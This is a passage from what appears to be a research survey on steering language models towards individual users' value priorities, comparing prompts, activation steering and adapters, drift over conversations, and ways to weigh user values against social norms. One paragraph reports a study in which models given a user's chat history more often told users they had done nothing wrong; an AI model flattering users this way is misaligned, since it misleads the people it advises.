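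The table also shows an automatic judge's average rating of the reasoning in the replies, on a scale of 1 to 5. The judge was told to assess whether the reasons supported the recommendation, whatever it was.

| What the system uses | Rank correlation with profile | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the user | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Demographics in the prompt | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| Full value profile in the prompt | 0.292 | 3.64 |
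| Selected values in the prompt | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Activation steering only | 0.336 | 3.46 |
| Activation steering and selected values in the prompt | 0.478 | 3.16 |
| Adapters only | 0.377 | 3.70 |
| Adapters and selected values in the prompt | 0.522 | 3.41 |

A second measure, which compares how large the differences between values are as well as their order, ranked the eight versions identically.

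Age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation added almost nothing, even though party affiliation had helped predict Americans' political opinions in Sorensen and colleagues' study. Adapters alone did about as well as naming the selected values in the prompt, and activation steering alone did worse. Combining either one with the prompt worked clearly better than the prompt alone.

Naming two selected values also worked better than giving the model the whole profile. Poole and Jahanbakhsh attribute this to concentrating on the values that matter to the question and contrasting them with the ones that matter less. The contrast seems essential. In a separate test on half as many replies, removing the lower priorities from the prompt reduced the correlation from 0.363 to 0.295, almost the same as for the full profile. This makes sense for dilemmas, where the lower priorities indicate which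 side should give way. A model told only that Omar values security and tradition could still treat independence as equally important.

The researchers repeated the experiment with two other models. Selecting values again did better than using the full profile, with correlations of 0.541 versus 0.399 on Qwen3-8B and 0.354 versus 0.214 on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. On Qwen3-8B, adding activation steering to the prompt raised the correlation only to 0.543 and lowered the reasoning score from 3.49 to 2.74. Adapters raised the correlation to 0.593. A developer whose model follows instructions well may therefore gain little from changing its internals.

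Conflicts like those in the scenarios occur in real use, but not often. Poole and Jahanbakhsh used a classifier on 10,000 opening messages from WildChat, a collection of conversations with chatbots, and found 92 requests for personal advice, of which 23 involved a conflict between values. They consider this a low estimate, because conflicts can also emerge later in a conversation or in other kinds of requests.

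### Which users get closer replies

The results depended on which value the user ranked highest. The next table compares, for seven of the nineteen values, the model without personalisation to the best method, which used adapters with selected values in the prompt.

| User's highest value | No personalisation | Best method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Power (dominance) | −0.04 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
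| Power (resources) | −0.04 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Security (personal) | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Self-direction (action) | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Benevolence (caring) | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Universalism (nature) | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.37 |

Poole and Jahanbakhsh conclude that self-enhancement values, the first three in the table, are the hardest to steer towards. They suspect that the cause is the values the model's replies reflect by default. If those replies lean towards caution and kindness, they will already be close to the values of a user who cares most about nature or other people, and further from those of a user who wants status or wealth.

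The figures fit this explanation, but "hardest to steer" is misleading. Personalisation improved the match between replies and values more for users who ranked power highest than for those who ranked caring or nature highest. Their replies still matched less well because the correlation had started slightly below zero.

Personal security did nearly as badly as dominance, which matters for Omar. Concern for one's own safety is a personal goal, like achievement and power, so a cautious model does not necessarily suit a cautious user. In the residency scenario, the model recommended staying at home by default, for the sake of the neighbours and the sister. Omar might also stay at home, but to keep his own life stable.

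### The cost in reasoning

The automatic judge gave lower reasoning scores to the more strongly personalised replies. On Llama, the lowest average was 2.78, when activation steering was combined with a prompt and both target values were personal goals such as achievement or self-direction.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh think part of this decline comes from the judge. Even when they changed only the prompt, replies that served personal goals scored 3.68, and those that served social goals scored 3.86. A judge biased against ambition could give ambitious replies lower scores for logic, despite its instructions.

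Human ratings partly support this view. In one study, 52 people rated 299 replies using the judge's instructions. Their average score fell from 4.10 for replies with no personalisation to 3.88 for those from the best method, while the judge's fell from 3.97 to 3.41. The drop therefore seems real but smaller than the judge's scores suggest. However, readers agreed little with each other (a weighted kappa of 0.10, where 0 is chance), and only slightly more with the judge (0.21).

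The study left out activation steering, which had the lowest scores and produced at least one reply with a mistake in reasoning. For a user who ranked achievement and self-direction highest, the model recommended the residency but warned that accepting it could mean missing the chance to create something important, which was actually the risk of turning it down.

### What readers noticed

In a second study, 51 people rated how strongly replies expressed certain values. Half of the replies had no personalisation and half came from the version with selected values in the prompt. The averages, on a scale from 1 to 6, were:

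| Values | No personalisation | Selected values in the prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected as targets | 4.44 | 4.62 | +0.19 |
| Also relevant to the scenario | 3.99 | 4.00 | +0.01 |
| Irrelevant | 3.23 | 3.24 | 0.00 |

Readers noticed the intended change in the target values and no change in the others, but the increase of 0.19 points was small. Even without personalisation, they rated the target values 1.21 points above the irrelevant ones because the scenarios were about the target values. The increase from personalisation was about a sixth of that difference.

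The automatic rater's scores correlated with readers' ratings of the same replies at 0.48, so they explain about a quarter of the variation in those ratings. Some of the rest must come from the readers, because people agree only moderately about which values a text expresses.

This is good evidence that selecting values, and also naming the less important ones, brings the emphasis of a reply closer to a questionnaire profile than listing the whole profile does. The result held for three models, and readers detected a shift in the right direction. The further gains from activation steering and adapters were measured only by the automatic rater. Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested readers on the prompt version because it has the weakest effect and doesn't change the model's style, and they expect agreement to be at least as good for the stronger methods. This is reasonable, but the adapters were trained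 on replies that GPT-4o had expanded, and the rater was GPT-4o-mini, which may detect security in a GPT model's wording more readily than a person would. Testing Gemini reduces this concern for prompts, but not for adapters.

Neither study tested whether a reply suited its reader. Poole and Jahanbakhsh told readers to ignore how important the values were to them, to avoid mixing the values in a reply with its other qualities. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model can respond to a stated perspective without representing it faithfully. A correlation of 0.522 doesn't show that Omar would recognise his own priorities in the reply, or that he would decide better after reading it. The correlation also describes a single reply, and *Model vs. User* (2026) reports that steering effects often fade or revert over a conversation.

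### How strongly to express a value

The selection rule discards how strongly a user holds each value. Omar's selection score is 1.5 for security and 0.25 for tradition, but the prompt describes him as strongly valuing both. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can express a value at one of four requested strengths: strongly values (+2), slightly values (+1), slightly rejects (−1) and strongly rejects (−2).

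Adapting a reply to a user's values first requires a more dependable measure of how strongly the reply supports or opposes each value. *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models* (2025) scores replies with a program that returns 1, 0 or −1 for each value, so it can't distinguish "slightly" from "strongly". Language models can give finer ratings, but when several models rated the same texts from −10 to 10, they disagreed 48% of the time about whether a text supported or opposed the value.

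VALUEFLOW therefore ranks texts instead of rating them. A language model orders the new reply among five reference texts whose scores are already known, and repeats this with other reference texts. The program then finds the score that makes these rankings most probable. For two texts with scores *θ₁* and *θ₂*, it assumes:

*P(first ranks above second) = exp(θ₁) / (exp(θ₁) + exp(θ₂))*

The utility model in ETHICS applied this rule to pairs of situations. For longer rankings, the program applies it repeatedly, choosing the top text and then the next from those that remain. This reduced disagreement about direction from 48% to 29%, and the scores also agreed better with ValueNet's labels. The scores are still far from exact, but the comparison suggests that Poole and Jahanbakhsh's results could change somewhat with a different model as the rater.

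Kim and colleagues then gave ten models 500 prompts. Grok-4, Gemma-3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 changed their replies the most, while Phi-4 and Claude Sonnet 4 changed theirs little, especially when instructed to reject benevolence or universalism. Some values were easier to adjust than others. Conformity barely changed in either direction, and models expressed more hedonism on request but not much less. Replies usually emphasised security so much already that there was little room to increase it.

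An agent may therefore have trouble stressing security more in a reply to Omar than it ordinarily does. It could adapt more for somebody who considers security unimportant. This doesn't contradict the weak match for personal security in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's results, because VALUEFLOW treats security as a single value. A reply can be generally cautious and still ignore what would make Omar's own life stable.

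The strengths also interfere with one another. Asking for more of two similar values produces more of both, and the effects roughly add up. With opposing values, models tend to favour one at the expense of the other. When the instructions set levels for five values at once, the one at +2 dominated, and requests to reject a value usually weakened it without reversing it. A value in mild conflict with the dominant one could fall even when the instructions asked for more of it. For example, asking for strong universalism and slight conformity could reduce conformity. This interference may be one reason a full profile in the prompt did worse than a short selection.

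The prompts asked models to answer as a person who holds the given values. This suits studies of how values appear in text, but for giving advice it has the same drawback as ValueNet's persona reward. VALUEFLOW also tested profiles on groups. Qwen3-32B predicted a group's most common survey answers with 59.1% accuracy when given a profile built from a small part of the group's answers, compared with 56.6% when given only the group's name.

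### When one value moves others

Another problem with activation steering is that the directions for different values can overlap, so steering along one also steers along the others. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, call this spillover and show how to correct for it.

Suppose the vectors for self-direction and stimulation each have length 1 and an overlap of 0.7, where 0 would mean that they are unrelated and 1 that they are identical. An agent wants to raise only self-direction for Ruth, so it requests the weights (1, 0). Adding the self-direction vector alone moves the activations by 1 along self-direction but also by 0.7 along stimulation. To prevent this, Pan and colleagues put all the overlaps in a table, known as a Gram matrix, and multiply the requested weights by its inverse:

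*steering strengths = G⁻¹ × requested weights*

In this example, the corrected strengths are 1.96 for self-direction and −1.37 for stimulation. The movement along self-direction is 1.96 − 0.7 × 1.37 = 1, and along stimulation it is 0.7 × 1.96 − 1.37 = 0. The program adds more of the self-direction vector and subtracts some of the stimulation vector. This requires only the vectors and no further training.

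The correction is exact for the activations, but later layers can still mix the values again, so the effect on the text needs testing. Pan and colleagues tested it with questions about climate change and four concerns: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and duties to future generations. For each pair of steered and ordinary replies from Llama-3.2-3B, another language model chose which one emphasised a given concern more. If steering had no effect, that model would choose the steered reply half the time.

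| Steering | Chosen for the target concern | Chosen for the other concerns | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without correction | 55.2% | 49.4% | 5.9 points |
| With correction | 56.8% | 42.9% | 14.0 points |

(The last column comes from unrounded figures.) The correction more than doubled the difference, but mainly by reducing emphasis on the other concerns. Even with the correction, the steered reply emphasised the target more in only 57% of comparisons.

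The effect was weaker on Llama-3.1-8B, the model Poole and Jahanbakhsh used. With vectors from principal component analysis, which they also used, the difference was 1.0 point without correction and 4.2 points with it. They added their vectors together without correction, so spillover could have caused some of the changes in their steered replies, although the two studies used different values and questions. Their readers never saw those replies.

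Pan and colleagues also tried instructing the model to emphasise the target. This gave a difference of 16.9 points, slightly more than the corrected steering did, though the gap could be due to chance. Combining the instruction with steering gave 27.7 points. As in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's experiment, a good prompt did at least as well as activation steering, and the two worked best together. In VALUEFLOW's tests, activation-based methods also gave only limited control.

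Some spillover between values may be desirable. If Schwartz's circle is right, a reply that gives more weight to security should usually also give more to conformity and less to stimulation. Poole and Jahanbakhsh rely on this to argue that two vectors are enough, since each should also move the reply towards neighbouring values and away from opposing ones.

Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, tested this assumption by checking whether steering vectors for 20 values form the circle that the theory predicts. With 20 values, neighbours are 18 degrees apart, so the expected similarity between two vectors is:

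*expected similarity = cos(number of steps apart × 18°)*

This predicts a similarity of 0.95 for neighbouring values, 0 for values a quarter of the circle apart and −1 for opposites. In a version of Qwen3.5-9B not trained to follow instructions, the best method's similarities correlated at 0.51 with these predictions. After instruction training, the correlation fell to 0.33. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's model also had instruction training, so its vectors may follow the circle only loosely.

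The result depended heavily on how the researchers obtained the vectors. Methods that compare activations for contrasting answers recovered part of the circle, and steering with the resulting vectors tended to raise neighbouring values and lower opposing ones. Methods that adjust a vector until the model is more likely to give the desired answers changed the target value about as effectively, but their vectors had no significant relation to the circle and affected other values less predictably. One of these methods trains its vector with an objective similar to DPO. Abootorabi and colleagues did not test adapters, but their result is a reason to check whether an adapter trained for security also changes what a reply conveys about other values, such as tolerance.

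Spillover that follows the circle can still misrepresent an individual user, since opposing values were only weakly opposed in the European survey. If Omar cares about independence nearly as much as security, a push towards security that also suppresses self-direction misrepresents him, even though it fits the theory. With Pan and colleagues' correction, an agent could give both values a positive weight. If the agent had only a few remarks from Omar about security and no evidence about his other values, it would have more reason to infer those values from the circle and revise its estimates when he told it more.

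## Whether the adaptation lasts through a conversation

People rarely decide whether to leave the family firm, or anything similar, in one exchange. They raise worries, reject suggestions and ask again, and every message adds text that competes with the agent's original instruction to stress security. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues tested how well steering persists over ten turns, including when the user steers in the opposite direction.

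### An assistant and a simulated user

The researchers had one language model play the assistant and another a user facing a decision. Five scenarios set self-direction against security, such as whether to spend savings on a personal project. Another five set universalism against power, such as whether to share information that gives one's team an advantage. One scenario is close to Omar's question. In it, the user has a stable job and a chance to work more independently for a less predictable income.

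Each scenario always began with the same user message. The simulated user then pressed for one value, for the opposing value, or for neither. The researchers also either steered the assistant towards one of the values or didn't steer it. They repeated each combination five times with three open models: Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B.

They compared four ways of steering. Two were fixed: an instruction in the prompt, and a vector added to the model's activations. The other two adapted to the conversation. For the adaptive instruction, a separate language model rated each reply from −2 (argues against the target value) to 2 (champions it), and a negative rating triggered a reminder, with firmer wording for −2. Adaptive activation steering changed the strength of the vector:

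*strength = α × σ(−h · v)*

As before, *h* stands for the activations, *v* for the steering vector and σ for the function that returns a number between 0 and 1. The program pushes less when the activations already point towards the target value, which makes *h · v* positive, and harder when they point away from it.

### Measuring the lean at each turn

To track the replies, Liscio and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates what a model's activations represent. They trained it on texts from ValueNet, ValueEval and FULCRA to give a score for each of the ten Schwartz values:

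*s = W × h + b*

*W* and *b* are numbers learned in training. After putting the ten scores on a common scale, the researchers subtracted one value's score from the other's at each turn *t*. For the job question:

*Aₜ = score for self-direction − score for security*

A positive *Aₜ* means the reply leans towards self-direction. The two summary measures are the average of *Aₜ* over the ten turns and the net drift, *A₁₀ − A₁*.

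The average lean over a conversation can hide a sharp fall, as one result for Qwen shows. The prompt instructed Qwen to stress self-direction while the user pressed for security. The lean was 2.10 in the first reply, but it fell to between 0.1 and 0.4 by the second turn and stayed there. If the last nine turns averaged 0.25, the average for the whole conversation would be 0.44, which looks like a moderate, steady lean even though nearly half of it would come from the first reply. The net drift of −1.96 shows the fall, which a test of single replies would have missed.

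The user's pressure explains only part of this fall. Qwen's lean dropped by 1.39 even when the instruction and the user both favoured self-direction, and by 0.87 when nobody pushed. Qwen seems to start with a strong lean on these questions and then moderate it. The probe may also contribute to the fall, because it was trained on short, separate texts but scored increasingly long conversations.

### How the default leaning affects the outcome

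Without steering or pressure, all three models leaned towards self-direction over security and, less strongly, towards universalism over power. When the user applied pressure without any steering, the replies moved towards the value the user pushed for. Pressure for power moved the average to the power side, but under pressure for security the average still favoured self-direction.

The assistant's steering and the user pushed in opposite directions in 48 combinations of model, value pair, direction and method. In 39 of them, the average ended up on the side of the model's default leaning, and it made little difference whether the steering or the user was pushing that way. The count would have been 24 if the steering had always prevailed, and also if the user had.

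Liscio and colleagues conclude that the model's bias decides which side prevails. Their result shows that the starting point often determines the advice when the steering and the user push in opposite directions, but not that steering against the default is weaker than steering with it. Suppose a model leans towards self-direction by 0.6, the steering moves it 0.5 towards security, and the user moves it 0.5 back. It ends at 0.6, which counts as a win for self-direction although the two pushes were equally strong.

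An unsteered conversation with Llama-70B shows the default leaning. The model's first reply was balanced, with a lean of 0.02. The user later described staying as a slow fade into boredom and leaving as a sharp crash. The model suggested that the crash could be a transformative experience, and the lean rose to 0.94. When the user worried about having an empty bank account after three months, the model recommended setting a financial floor, and the lean fell to −0.22. If Omar presents his options evenly, such a model might push him towards leaving, but asking about money could reduce that lean.

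These results are compatible with VALUEFLOW's finding that models already emphasise security heavily, because a reply can emphasise security and still emphasise self-direction more. The two studies also used different models and questions, so a developer should measure the default leaning of the model they use on the kinds of questions its users ask.

### Fading instructions and repetitive text

In Omar's usual situation, his agent has an instruction to stress security and he keeps talking about security himself, so the two don't conflict. The next table covers this case. Positive drift means the replies moved back towards self-direction. Coherence is another language model's rating of the text from 0 to 100, averaged over the conversation.

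| Model | Measure | Instruction | Adaptive instruction | Activation steering | Adaptive activation steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Drift | −0.09 | −0.39 | −0.06 | −0.86 |
| Qwen3-14B | Coherence | 78.5 | 81.4 | 25.0 | 46.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Drift | 1.25 | 1.04 | −0.48 | −0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Coherence | 92.8 | 93.1 | 28.5 | 74.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Drift | 0.89 | 0.92 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
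| Llama-3.1-70B | Coherence | 92.9 | 92.8 | 79.3 | 84.2 |

With an instruction, both Llama models drifted back towards self-direction even though the user kept pressing for security. Without an instruction, they drifted by only 0.09 and 0.03 under the same pressure. The instruction's effect was therefore probably strong at first and then wore off. In the equivalent test for power, Llama-8B had returned to favouring universalism by turn 7. The text stayed fluent throughout, so a user might not notice the change.

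Activation steering drifted back less, but it often ruined the text. In one conversation, Llama-70B kept repeating the words "lack of". The drift figures are also less impressive because a model that keeps repeating itself has little opportunity to drift. Llama-70B stayed fairly coherent on average, but its replies hardly leaned towards security (by 0.03 with fixed steering and 0.05 with adaptive steering), so its low drift is weak evidence that the steering lasts.

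Whether the text broke down depended on the direction of steering. All three models became less coherent when steered towards security, but not when steered towards self-direction. With the other pair of values, Qwen broke down when steered towards power, and the Llama models broke down when steered towards universalism. The Llama models already favoured universalism, so steering against a model's default leaning can't be the only cause.

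Stronger steering did not reliably help either. Raising the steering strength on Llama-8B from 4 to 5 cut coherence from 28.5 to 11.6 and barely changed the average lean towards security (from −0.33 to −0.35). The adaptive methods solved neither problem. Reminders reduced Llama-8B's drift away from power from 1.15 to 0.18 but had little effect on security. Adaptive activation steering delayed the repetition but did not prevent it.

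A more carefully made vector may work better. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) steered Llama-3.1-70B to be more or less inclined to form a relationship with the user. They trained 32 vectors, partly on multi-turn conversations, and chose one that balanced a strong effect with coherent text. Steering caused no significant loss of coherence in a test with 297 people, and they then used the vector in a four-week trial with 2,028 people.

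They also simulated users who asked the model to change its manner halfway through a conversation. The model's score for relationship-seeking moved by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale with the vector, but dropped by 3.9 to 4.5 points with prompts alone. This stability suited an experiment in which participants were not supposed to change the model's behaviour. It could be a fault in an adviser, which should be able to follow Omar if he decides he wants to be bolder.

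### How far to trust the probe

The case for drift in values depends heavily on the probe. When one text expresses a value and another doesn't, the probe scores the first higher about 82 to 84% of the time. It is weaker at judging how strongly a text expresses a value, especially for power, where its scores correlated at only 0.24 to 0.30 with the graded labels. Liscio and colleagues did not check its scores for the conversations against human judgments.

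The sample conversations give some reason to doubt that the adaptation lasts. The reply that repeated "lack of" scored 0.87 towards self-direction, the same as the balanced list of considerations that opened the conversation. In another conversation, the user asked about working part-time for their current employer to keep some security. The reply supported this compromise, and the probe scored it 1.38 towards self-direction, though many readers would probably call the reply balanced.

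Random errors like these should partly cancel out over many conversations, but systematic errors won't. The probe's training counted ValueNet's examples of situations that hinder security as 0 for security, which could cause a systematic error. As with ValueNet's own scores, a reply that warns Omar about losing his income might get a low security score even though it addresses his main concern.

Another limitation is that a single model, Gemma 4, simulated the user. Its instructions were to press for a particular value, while a real person may waver, change the subject or argue more persuasively. The experiment also covers only two pairs of values, so it can't show whether others, such as tradition or hedonism, would fade in the same way.

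### Evidence from other conversations

Research on assigned personas supports the finding that instructions fade. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the personas of eight fictional characters and tested them over more than 100 rounds. The models gradually returned to how they behaved without a persona. By the end, the number of wording patterns that distinguished responses with a persona from those without one had fallen by 41%. Larger models kept their personas better, but even the largest lost some of the effect.

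The personas faded faster when users asked for help with tasks than when they asked the characters about themselves. This is discouraging for an adviser, because Omar will mostly ask about savings, contracts and insurance rather than about his values. But keeping up a vampire persona for 100 rounds is a different task from giving weight to security, and few real conversations last that long.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes a possible explanation from earlier research, that as the conversation grows, the model gives relatively less attention to its original instructions and more to everything said since. This would explain why an instruction can lose its effect even when the user agrees with it.

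However, models don't always return to their default behaviour. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely three models' activations matched their usual helpful-assistant persona in simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to this persona when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. The content of the latest user message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in the models' position relative to the persona, but only 10% of the variation in how far they moved from their previous position. Omar's latest message may therefore matter more than the number of turns so far.

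Other evidence suggests that values drift very little. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) gave simulated people profiles from the World Values Survey and followed them through repeated conversations. With GPT-4o, only 1.9% of them changed their overall position under the stricter of two criteria. But the study measured change from the first two conversations rather than from the profiles, and many people with moderate profiles ended up more traditional and more concerned with survival than their profiles specified. A model can misrepresent someone consistently from the start, so a low drift score doesn't show that the representation is accurate.

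Evidence from real users is scarcer and mostly concerns agreement with the user. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 American students. They then asked several models about personal conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. Adding a summary of the student's conversations raised the rate at which models suggested the narrator had done nothing wrong by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change.

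A history of conversations can thus make a model agree more with the user, but the model may still fail to apply the user's priorities. It could assure Omar that he is right to leave, for example, without considering what he would live on. In a separate test, the students rated how well explanations of political issues matched their own views. Access to a student's history improved the match only when the model had inferred those views correctly.

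*Values in the Wild* (2025) examined real conversations with Claude and found that Claude expressed the same values as the user in about 20% of supportive replies, but only 1.2% of replies that strongly resisted the user. These figures don't show how the replies changed from turn to turn, so the best evidence on whether value steering lasts still comes from simulated users.

### Users whose priorities oppose the default

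Fading affects Ruth and Omar differently. If the model leans towards self-direction by default, Ruth will keep getting replies that suit her even after the steering stops working, while Omar's replies will suit him less and Ruth more. A developer who tests the agent mostly on people like Ruth could conclude that the personalisation works even though it has no effect by the fifth turn.

A better test would be to steer the agent towards each side of a value conflict, run full conversations, and compare the later replies with those of the same model without steering. If the replies are equally good for Ruth with and without steering, she may not need it, but if they are equally poor for Omar, the steering has failed.

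For Omar, the agent could select the relevant priorities again at every turn and place them next to his latest message, instead of stating them once at the start. This is reasonable because the latest message had so much influence in the conversations Lu and colleagues studied. But the adaptive instructions in *Model vs. User* also included reminders during the conversation, and these did little to stop the drift away from security. Repeating Omar's priorities may help on some models, but a developer would have to check the later replies to find out.

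## When a user's values conflict with social norms or with the user's interests

An agent that applies a user's priorities will sometimes get requests that other people would object to or that work against the user's own plans. Suppose Ruth has decided to leave the family firm, wants to open her own shop as soon as possible, and asks the agent to help plan her exit. Her contract lets her leave at once, but the custom is for relatives to give three months' notice, and her brother will have to cover her work.

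### Three ways to combine norms and values

An agent could treat norms as fixed limits. It would discard every option that breaks a norm and let Ruth's values choose among the rest. It could instead score each option on both counts and add the scores, with a weight *w* for the norm:

*score = w × fit with the norm + (1 − w) × fit with the user's values*

Or it could treat the norm as a default, which it follows until Ruth tells it otherwise. With invented scores from 0 to 1, her options look like this:

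| Notice | Fit with the custom | Fit with Ruth's values | Sum with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| One month | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.70 |
| Three months | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| Six months | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.55 |

With fixed limits, only three and six months are allowed, and three fits Ruth's values better. The weighted sum gives one month the highest score. If the custom is a default and Ruth says she knows about it and doesn't want to follow it, the agent helps her leave at once.

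Fixed limits protect Ruth's brother however strongly she feels, but they treat a custom about notice as strictly as a rule against theft. The weighted sum allows a compromise, but the result depends on a number that somebody has to choose. One month comes out best only if *w* is between 0.25 and about 0.56. Norm collections don't supply this number, because the share of people who agree with a custom doesn't show how much it should count against someone's plans. A default leaves the decision to Ruth, which works well for customs that mainly concern her but also lets her waive a protection meant for her brother.

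A developer can use fixed limits to prevent serious harm to other people and adjustable defaults for matters of taste and custom. Company documents on how assistants should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, combine the two. A user who ranks power highly still can't get help with weapons of mass destruction, but users can change much of an assistant's manner, such as how blunt it is. Ruth's case lies between these extremes, because the custom is minor but someone else bears some of the consequences.

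### Elessar: weighing the values of everyone affected

In Ruth's table, the custom stands in for her brother's interests. *Elessar* (Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues, 2020) represents other people's interests directly. Its framework is for personal agents that have one main user but also consider anyone else their actions affect. Complying with a norm, or being punished for breaking it, only changes how well an action scores on people's values, and the framework doesn't enforce the norm.

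In their example, a student called Frank is in Times Square with his uncle Harold. Frank has promised to keep his mother, Grace, informed of his location, and he enjoys posting it publicly. Harold values his privacy and has forbidden Frank to share his location with the public. Frank's app must decide who gets to see where they are:

1. It scores each action for each person's values, here pleasure, privacy, recognition and security.
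2. For each value, it calculates how far the action falls short of the best available one, on a scale from 0 to 1, and multiplies this by the weight the person gives the value. The result is a loss.
3. It adds up all the losses to get *S* and records the largest single loss as *R*.
4. It rescales *S* and *R* so that each runs from 0 for the best action to 1 for the worst, and combines them:

*Q = k × rescaled S + (1 − k) × rescaled R*

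The action with the lowest *Q* wins, if its lead is large enough or it also has the lowest *S* and *R*. Otherwise the agent may choose any of the close contenders. Ajmeri and colleagues set *k* to 0.5 and gave Harold's privacy a weight of 4, compared with 1 or 2 for everything else:

| Share with | Frank's losses | Harold's losses | *S* | *R* | *Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 | 0.50 |
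| Common friends | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Only Grace | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0.17 |

Sharing the location with everyone gives the lowest total loss but greatly reduces Harold's privacy, so the app shares it only with Grace. This choice also keeps Frank's promise and respects Harold's ban. If *k* were above 0.75, the total would count for more and the app would post the location publicly.

The result also depends on how *R* is calculated. Ajmeri and colleagues describe it as the worst regret of any individual, but the formula takes the largest loss on any one value. Frank's losses are spread over pleasure, recognition and security, so none of them exceeds 2. If *R* used each person's total loss, it would be 5 for telling only Grace and 4 for the public post. The public post would then be better on both measures, and Harold would lose his privacy. A developer who wants to protect the person who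 loses most therefore has to decide whether to compare people's total losses or their losses on single values.

The researchers tested the method in a simulated society of 580 agents, based on a survey of 58 university students about sharing their location. They compared the method with following only the main user's values, always choosing the most restrictive option, and choosing the option most of the people involved preferred.

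| Strategy | Average experience | Worst individual experience | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elessar | 1.305 | −0.568 | 0.279 |
| Main user only | 1.226 | −1.138 | 0.247 |
| Most restrictive | 1.065 | −1.554 | 0.218 |
| Majority | 1.276 | −1.154 | 0.241 |

Fairness is higher when the gap between the best and worst experiences is smaller. Elessar roughly halved the worst loss compared with serving only the main user, and it also improved the average. The most restrictive option did worst on all three measures, so caution isn't automatically fair. However, the simulation used experience scores set in advance, based on the survey, and involved no real users. It shows that the rule works as designed when the agent knows everyone's values.

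Ruth's agent knows her brother's values only through what she says about him. People would also have a reason to exaggerate their concerns, because a higher weight gives those concerns more protection. Ajmeri and colleagues acknowledge that unethical agents could exploit ethical ones, and suggest that social sanctions may be necessary.

*The Jiminy Advisor* (2018) proposes including several parties in a different way, by keeping each one's norms separate and comparing their arguments. A smart-home agent, for example, might answer to the family, the manufacturer and the law. According to *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), the advisor first checks whether the arguments already resolve the dilemma. If they don't, it combines the parties' norms to see whether their joint knowledge resolves it. If that also fails, it uses rules about whose view takes priority in that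 context.

Looking for an agreement first is sensible, because some conflicts disappear with more information. Ruth's brother may only need someone to run the payroll, which she could do from her shop. But Ajmeri and colleagues object that an outcome everyone accepts isn't necessarily fair, and *The Jiminy Advisor* itself leaves fair treatment of all parties as an open problem.

### Respect for the user and protection for others

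In favour of personal priorities, Poole and Jahanbakhsh argue that the usual training methods assume a small central group can decide what a good response is for everyone. This works for factual questions, but on careers or family conflicts the model may take a stance that doesn't suit the user. Ruth will live with most of the consequences of her decision. If an agent presses her to stay because most crowdworkers would, it imposes the majority's priorities on her, and it may do the same to many other users.

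Supporters of general norms can reply that users rarely bear all the consequences. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls the others affected indirect stakeholders. When a doctor uses a model to write clinical notes, they include the patient, the family and the insurer. None of them can instruct the model, so if it serves only the user, their interests count only as far as the user cares about them.

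Norms give these absent people some protection without requiring the agent to know their values. Norms are also public, so others can predict what the agent will do, and they still apply when the agent's inferred profile of a user is wrong. Chen and colleagues cite an international engineering initiative that proposes autonomous systems in human communities should follow those communities' social and moral norms.

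But a norm can itself be unjust. Ajmeri and colleagues call compliance with norms a weak standard and, following Rawls, ask that a decision also be fair to those it affects worst. A family might expect its daughters, but not its sons, to stay in the firm. Enforcing this custom would take away Ruth's independence without protecting anyone from serious harm. The dispute over Delphi showed that evidence of people's approval of a norm doesn't establish that an agent should enforce it.

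Much of the disagreement therefore depends on who would be worse off. The case for personal priorities is strong when that is mainly the user, but if it is somebody who isn't present, the agent has more reason to follow a norm, or at least to raise that person's interests. The agent could help Ruth leave without notice and still point out that her brother will need time to find a replacement.

### When users want something that works against them

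A request can also conflict with the user's own interests. Suppose Omar asks the agent to help him save a year's income before he decides about his job. Two months later, he asks it to book a holiday that would use up the savings.

Chen and colleagues describe such cases as conflicts between current desires and long-term goals or values, and see them as one reason to have support agents. They draw on Iason Gabriel's list of what an AI system could follow: a person's instructions, intentions, preferences as shown by behaviour, interests or values. Omar's instruction is to book the holiday, but it may be in his interest to keep the money, and his security score also supports keeping it. Gabriel's category of values is broader than Omar's value priorities because it covers what the system morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it.

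Chen and colleagues want the agent and the user to discuss the situation and decide together how to balance short-term and long-term needs. The agent could remind Omar of his savings goal and ask whether it has changed. If he still wants the holiday, the agent should book it. This is less paternalistic than refusing, because the agent holds him to a standard he set himself and lets him revise it. The earlier goal doesn't automatically take priority, since Omar may have learned that he needs rest more than savings. A threat to his life would justify a firmer response, which is another reason to keep some limits fixed.

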